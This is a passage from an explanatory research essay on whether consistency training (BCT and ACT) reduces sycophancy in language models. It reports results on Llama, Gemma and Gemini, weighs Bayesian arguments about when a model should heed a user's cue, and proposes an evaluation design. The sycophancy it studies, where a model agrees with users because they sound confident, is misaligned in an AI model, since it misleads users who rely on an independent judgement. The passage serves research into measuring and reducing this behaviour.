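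ACT made these models more sycophantic by an average of 18.8 percentage points, and reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average, but the results varied so much between runs that the direction of the effect is uncertain. Africa and Mani explain that the models' answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic, so consistency training reinforced the sycophancy. The experiments on Gemma and Gemini started from ordinary models whose clean answers were usually sound, so their results don't conflict with these.

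The risk that consistency training will increase sycophancy also depends on a model's earlier training. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but lowered it by 0.2 points in versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani therefore recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before using consistency training, and testing for it again afterwards.

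Consistency training doesn't automatically remove other spurious correlations either. Africa and Mani trained models on restaurant reviews in which a mention of "ambiance" went with certain ratings, then reversed the relationship in the test data. Five methods that train on answers the model generated or selected helped in 50% of 173 runs, no better than chance. BCT helped in 70% of its 20 runs and ACT in 30%, but neither result was statistically significant.

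### The case for ignoring a correct cue

A defender of consistency training can reply that a cue, by definition, is not valid evidence, so a model should ignore it whether or not it points to the right answer. A student who asks a model to check an answer wants an independent opinion. If the model agrees only because the student sounded sure, the student learns nothing from its agreement, even when the answer is correct.

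Bayes' rule supports this reply when the person making the suggestion is no more reliable than chance. With four options, a random suggestion is right 25% of the time and should not change the model's probabilities. The cues in Gupta and colleagues' training data were right only about 20% of the time, which in the earlier example should lower the probability of the suggested option from 30% to 24%. But if users are right 80% of the time, that probability should rise to 84%, and a model that ignores their suggestions loses useful evidence. The objection is therefore stronger for a model that advises experts than for one that grades guesses on a test.

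The defender can also point out that Gupta and colleagues used small models that answered with a single letter. A model that reasons could check a suggestion instead of trusting or ignoring it, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did when it redid its arithmetic after a challenge. But larger models may have the same problem. In an experiment by Tang and Khanna, cited by Gupta and colleagues, two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, trained on targets equivalent to BCT's, agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer. This isn't necessarily a loss if the models still find the answer themselves.

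Consistency training would have a more serious flaw if it made models ignore good arguments as well as bare opinions. Gupta and colleagues cite Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, who found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion. The cues that Gupta and colleagues used contained no arguments, so their experiments couldn't test whether BCT and its variants have this effect.

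A decisive evaluation would give models the same questions before and after training, with four kinds of user message: a correct opinion, a wrong opinion, a sound argument for the correct answer, and a flawed argument for a wrong one. The defender would be right if opinions lost their influence but sound arguments kept theirs, while the objection would hold if sound arguments lost as much influence as opinions. The test should include questions the model can't answer unaided, since it most needs to learn from the user on those. It should also vary the user's reliability, as stated in the prompt, to see whether a trained model still gives more weight to an expert than to someone guessing.

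The evaluation should use reasoning models, move the messages to different positions and include types of cue that didn't appear in training. It should record whether the models mention a cue that changed their answer. A control trained on the same answers without cues would separate the effect of consistency training from that of fine-tuning alone.

The same test could compare consistency training with methods that reward correct answers directly. In a study described by Gupta and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time, and rewarded correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. The trained models continued to perform well when the cue was right, but the method requires the correct answers to be known.
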